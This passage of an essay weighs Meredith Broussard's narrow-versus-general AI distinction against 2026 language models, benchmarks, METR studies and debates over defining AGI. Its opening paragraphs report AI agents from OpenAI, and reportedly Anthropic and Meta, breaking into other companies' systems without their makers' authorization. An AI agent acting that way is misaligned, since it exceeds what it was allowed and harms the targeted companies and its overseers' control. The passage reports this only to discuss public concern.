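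By late 2026, the recorded conduct of AI systems had given people a further reason for concern. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI released its own report on the breach in August. Barrett describes a meeting with a member of Congress in suburban New Jersey where his neighbors, who had been reading about the breach, asked about machines taking over the world.

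Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, discusses public opinion alongside this and similar intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta. In five national polls that year, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The intrusions can't be the whole explanation, because the earliest poll found 59 percent saying so in January. None of the questions Hendrix reproduces asked people where their opinion came from, so the polls don't rule out film as an influence.

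Broussard has a good reply to the July incident. Software can break into a company without being conscious or hating anyone, so the break-in is no evidence for a Hollywood-style mind, and it came nowhere near causing extinction. A real system harmed a real company, and she has always said that this kind of harm deserves attention.

However, the reply broadens her subject. Her examples of present harm are mostly systems that do their assigned jobs badly or unfairly. After July, the list also has to include systems that do things their makers never authorized, which is the part of the film plot she has encouraged people to set aside. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like science fiction, and calling them "Hollywood AI" is an easy way to do that.

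## Does the distinction fit the AI systems of today?

Generative AI was still new when Broussard published her book in 2018. She has since made two main claims about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She told Vo in 2023 that they are "frozen in time", and wrote in her 2025 thesis that they produce "mediocrity, not excellence". The first claim is about what a model can learn after its training ends, and the second is about the quality of its output. Both could be true of a system that works in hundreds of fields, so neither implies that LLMs are narrow.

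She does not seem to have revised either claim. Her faculty page, New York University's *Meredith Broussard*, lists no article or interview after April 16, 2025, and no later statement by her on narrow or general AI has been found. Systems that companies have released since then can therefore be used to test her distinction, but not anything she has said about those systems.

### Frozen in time

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that really came next more probable. The penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so it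 rises from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 4.6 when p is 0.01.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Broussard's example was the free version of ChatGPT, whose training data ended, as far as she knew, in September 2021. She told Vo that the cutoff hardly matters for building a birdhouse, but that attitudes to race, gender and disability had changed since then, and a model whose data ended in 2021 would not reflect the change.

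She is right that chatting with a model does not by itself change its weights. However, according to an editor's note in the same interview, the paid version of ChatGPT would be able to search the web through Bing. Search software puts the pages it finds into the model's context window, the text the model can draw on while it answers, so its answers can include that morning's news even if its weights are old.

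Today's AI models still do not learn from experience as an employee does. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on the AI industry, compares them to consultants whom a client can hire only once. Each consultant can read what the previous ones left behind, but does a limited amount of work before another takes over. This is a serious limitation, but a smaller one than having no information from after 2021.

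### Popular words and correct answers

Broussard says the writing is mediocre because LLMs "select for words that are popular, not good". This is roughly right about the first stage of training, which rewards a model for matching what people have written, but it leaves out much of what developers do next. Broussard does acknowledge a later stage, which she suggests gave Google's summaries their repetitive template.

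Developers began selling "reasoning" models in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers train them by rewarding correct results. If a computer can check the answer, as it can with many math problems and software bugs, the training favors whatever works, even if few people have ever written it. The finished model still produces one token at a time, so "next-token prediction" accurately describes how it produces text, but we can infer little from that about how good the text will be.

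Developers have also connected models to tools, so that a model can run a program, read the error message and try again. Obsolete reports that progress after 2024 came mostly in technical fields with checkable answers, while writing stagnated. This gives some support to Broussard, who complained mainly about prose.

### The NotebookLM test

Her evidence came from NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents its users supply. On October 8, 2024, Broussard uploaded a PDF of *Artificial Unintelligence* and asked for a summary thirteen times, once for the introduction and once for each of the twelve chapters. She expected good results because the book had already been included, without her permission, in a dataset that developers commonly used for training, and because she thought that uploading it would "re-train a smaller model" on the text. She was wrong about the retraining.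 By her own later explanation, the upload went into the context window of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which does not change the model's weights.

She found the first two summaries close to adequate, but the one for chapter 1 wrongly described kindergarten children collecting pocket money. In the book, the children count all the pockets in their classroom every week and usually get the total slightly wrong, because they are still learning to count. Broussard calls them "kindergarten pocket data collectors" and uses them to show that every dataset contains human error.

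Most of the summaries also had footnotes with links, but the links Broussard clicked led to unrelated passages. The thirteen summaries filled ten manuscript pages with bullet points and bold type, and she found them boring. The program recommended less bold type when she asked for a critique of them. When she asked for a critique of the whole book, it replied that it had only excerpts. Broussard suspected that this reply was either made up or a way to avoid copyright claims, but the software may have passed the model only part of the book.

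Broussard attributes Gemini's use of "pocket money" to the phrase being more common than "pocket data", which she checked on Google Trends. But Google Trends measures what people search for, not what was in Gemini's training data. A model also does not choose a word just by how often it follows the previous one. It calculates the probability of "money" after "pocket" in a summary of a chapter about counting pockets, which differs from the probability of "money" after "pocket" in general.

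Her explanation could still be partly right, since a system may use a common phrase even when the context calls for a different one, and this mistake looks like an example. A single example cannot show whether this or ordinary misreading was the cause. A better test would be to put other odd phrases into the chapter and count how often the summaries replaced them with familiar ones.

The exercise has obvious weaknesses as a test of quality. Broussard tried one product, once per chapter, and judged the results against her own writing. She admits, "Obviously, I prefer my own work because I'm the one who wrote it." Readers who did not know which summaries came from a machine would have been better judges of whether the prose was dull. But nobody was better placed than Broussard to notice that the pockets had turned into money, and anyone could have checked the footnotes. The errors are therefore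 good evidence about NotebookLM in October 2024, but the evidence for her general verdict of mediocrity is much weaker.

The test also shows that NotebookLM was already much less narrow than Bailiwick, Broussard's campaign-finance software, though she does not discuss this. Bailiwick took a year to plan and build and did one kind of job. NotebookLM summarized chapters on school textbooks, self-driving cars and campaign finance, gave passable definitions of narrow and general AI, and criticized its own style. It may have done all these jobs in a mediocre way, but how well it did them is a separate question from how narrow it was.

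### Elections and school buses

In the spring of 2024, Broussard worked with Proof News, an investigative startup, on another, larger test, which checked what five major chatbots would say about that year's US presidential election. Twenty-six people, 22 of them her students, spent a total of 320 hours on it. The chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time, although their makers had promised to do better. This fits her warning a year earlier, in Marketplace's *Bias generated by technology is more than a glitch, expert says* (McCarty Carino, 2023), that nothing ChatGPT produces "is guaranteed to be true".

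The result applies to chatbots as they were in the spring of 2024, so we cannot infer from it how often their successors are wrong. Even a much lower error rate would matter when people ask where or when to vote. The test is evidence about whether people should trust these systems, which is the practical point of Broussard's distinction, but not about how many kinds of task the systems can do.

Broussard's best-known forecast about machines in the physical world is that a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash". She had reason to be wary, because her first ride in a self-driving car, in 2007, nearly killed her in a Boeing parking lot. But any fleet that drives far enough will have a crash, even with human drivers, so the fair comparison is crashes per mile against human drivers on similar roads. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which counts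 against the broader idea that computers cannot handle ordinary streets, though Obsolete notes that autonomous vehicles still need some human intervention. Even an excellent safety record for taxis would not show that a self-driving school bus is safe, because a bus is heavier and stops where children cross the road. A bus that could only drive would still be narrow AI, however well it drove.

### How narrow are general-purpose models?

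Some specialists still describe the field much as Broussard does. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls artificial intelligence "almost always narrow or special intelligence", because researchers typically limit themselves to one domain. That description fits AlphaGo and the Titanic decision tree, but it is hard to apply to today's leading general-purpose models.

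One of these models can work in several unrelated fields. Obsolete reports that the leading ones have earned gold-medal scores in international math and programming olympiads and outscored science PhDs on tests in their own fields. On a benchmark of realistic computer use, the best agent scored 12 percent in April 2024, compared with 72 percent for people. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 72.7 percent for its model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and its creator says it wrote all of Claude Cowork, which is much the same agent with a user interface.

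We can't tell how many kinds of problem a system can solve from a description of its output. Someone could defend the word "narrow" by saying that an LLM performs only one task, predicting tokens, but by the same reasoning a person performs only one task, moving muscles. The Titanic tree can output only 1 or 0, whereas an LLM can use tokens to write a proof or a program.

These achievements contradict Broussard's claim if it means that every existing system is built for a particular task. They are not evidence that a model is conscious or wants anything, so they do not contradict her claim that Hollywood's machines are imaginary.

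Other results show how uneven the models are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long they take a person. As Obsolete recounts, the best model in March 2025 could complete tasks of around 50 minutes half the time on a coding-focused benchmark. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached almost 12 hours. METR also found progress on all nine other benchmarks it examined, but at very different levels. Models that could handle coding tasks of more than an hour struggled with visual computer tasks that take a person more than a few minutes, such as updating a spreadsheet from photographs of receipts.

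High scores can also overstate how useful the work is. In another METR study, maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written solutions that had passed automated tests. This supports Broussard's word "mediocrity" better than the NotebookLM test does, because it covers many pieces of work and the judges were responsible for the projects. Perhaps "mediocrity" fits best where an automatic check misses part of what people want.

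Findings like these go out of date quickly. In an experiment with models from early 2025, METR let experienced programmers use AI tools on some tasks but not on others. The programmers felt about 20 percent more productive with AI, but it cut their output by 19 percent. In a follow-up that August, returning programmers were nearly 20 percent more productive with the tools. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because many programmers stayed out of the follow-up rather than work without AI.

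### What would count as general?

A well-known attempt to resolve this is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It separates depth, or how well a system performs, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the scheme put the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved a higher level, "Competent AGI", for what most people had meant by AGI.

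The scheme has several levels of depth but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this in 2025 and proposed five levels instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their version suits today's AI systems better, because a model that does hundreds of things, some of them badly, is neither narrow nor general in Broussard's sense.

*Physical AI* (2026), a work on AI that acts in the physical world, adds that generality is always relative to a stated scope, standard of performance and budget. It also treats the ability to learn new skills efficiently as part of generality. Broussard's phrase "frozen in time" is therefore relevant after all, because a system that cannot build on its experience is less general than its current skills suggest.

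The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all at UC San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they begin by removing requirements that no individual human meets, such as perfection and mastery of every subject. They also drop the requirement for a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

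Chen and colleagues then judge LLMs as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence. They hold that LLMs have passed the first two of three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, and in a March 2025 experiment judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues do not require because few humans achieve it.

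The weak point is the inference from test results to general competence. We can infer a lot about a person from an olympiad medal because people who can win one can usually also keep a calendar and learn a new job. Obsolete points out that if millions of people with such test scores appeared overnight, we would expect them to transform the economy, but the models had not done so. METR's study of rejected code suggests that, for the models it covered, test results were an unreliable guide to performance on the job.

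This is close to the main objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks are poor evidence of it because developers can train for them. They also stress that different processes can produce the same answer. In one study they cite, LLMs often matched people's final ratings of news sources' reliability, but gave confident ratings when people held back for lack of evidence.

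A different process matters here only if it causes some failure, and overconfidence is one. Other parts of their reply are less convincing. They play down correct AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because the models mainly recombined existing techniques. Mathematicians often do the same, so this alone does not separate machines from people. They also require "autonomous goal-directed behavior", whereas Chen and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from intelligence, and more evidence about mathematics will not resolve that disagreement.

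If Chen and colleagues are right, Broussard's statement to Congress that general AI is "entirely imaginary" is now false. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right, general AI still does not exist, but today's AI may not all be narrow, because a system can fall well short of general intelligence and still be far too versatile to call narrow.

### Are the terms any use?

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted this claim with recent research papers that said it had not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the term itself is the problem, because the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Obsolete considers "AGI" "abused past the point of usefulness" and proposes asking instead whether a machine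 can do a whole job indefinitely, without people having to complete the work. That question is easier to test, although it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for.

Some critics have the same doubt about "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the word doesn't refer to any one thing, and that attacking "AI" as if it did encourages people to imagine an autonomous agent, which benefits the companies selling it. Bender lists protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and text generation among the unrelated technologies that share the name. She sees grouping them together as a sales pitch, because it suggests that one piece of technology can do all these tasks.

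That criticism is weaker than it was. Obsolete answers that a shared method, deep learning, has driven progress in nearly all these areas since about 2012, and general-purpose models now do several of the jobs on Bender's list. But the warning still matters when someone is deciding whether to rely on a particular product. A police face-matching program and ChatGPT may both use deep learning, but ChatGPT's skill at math is no reason to trust the police program's choice of suspect.
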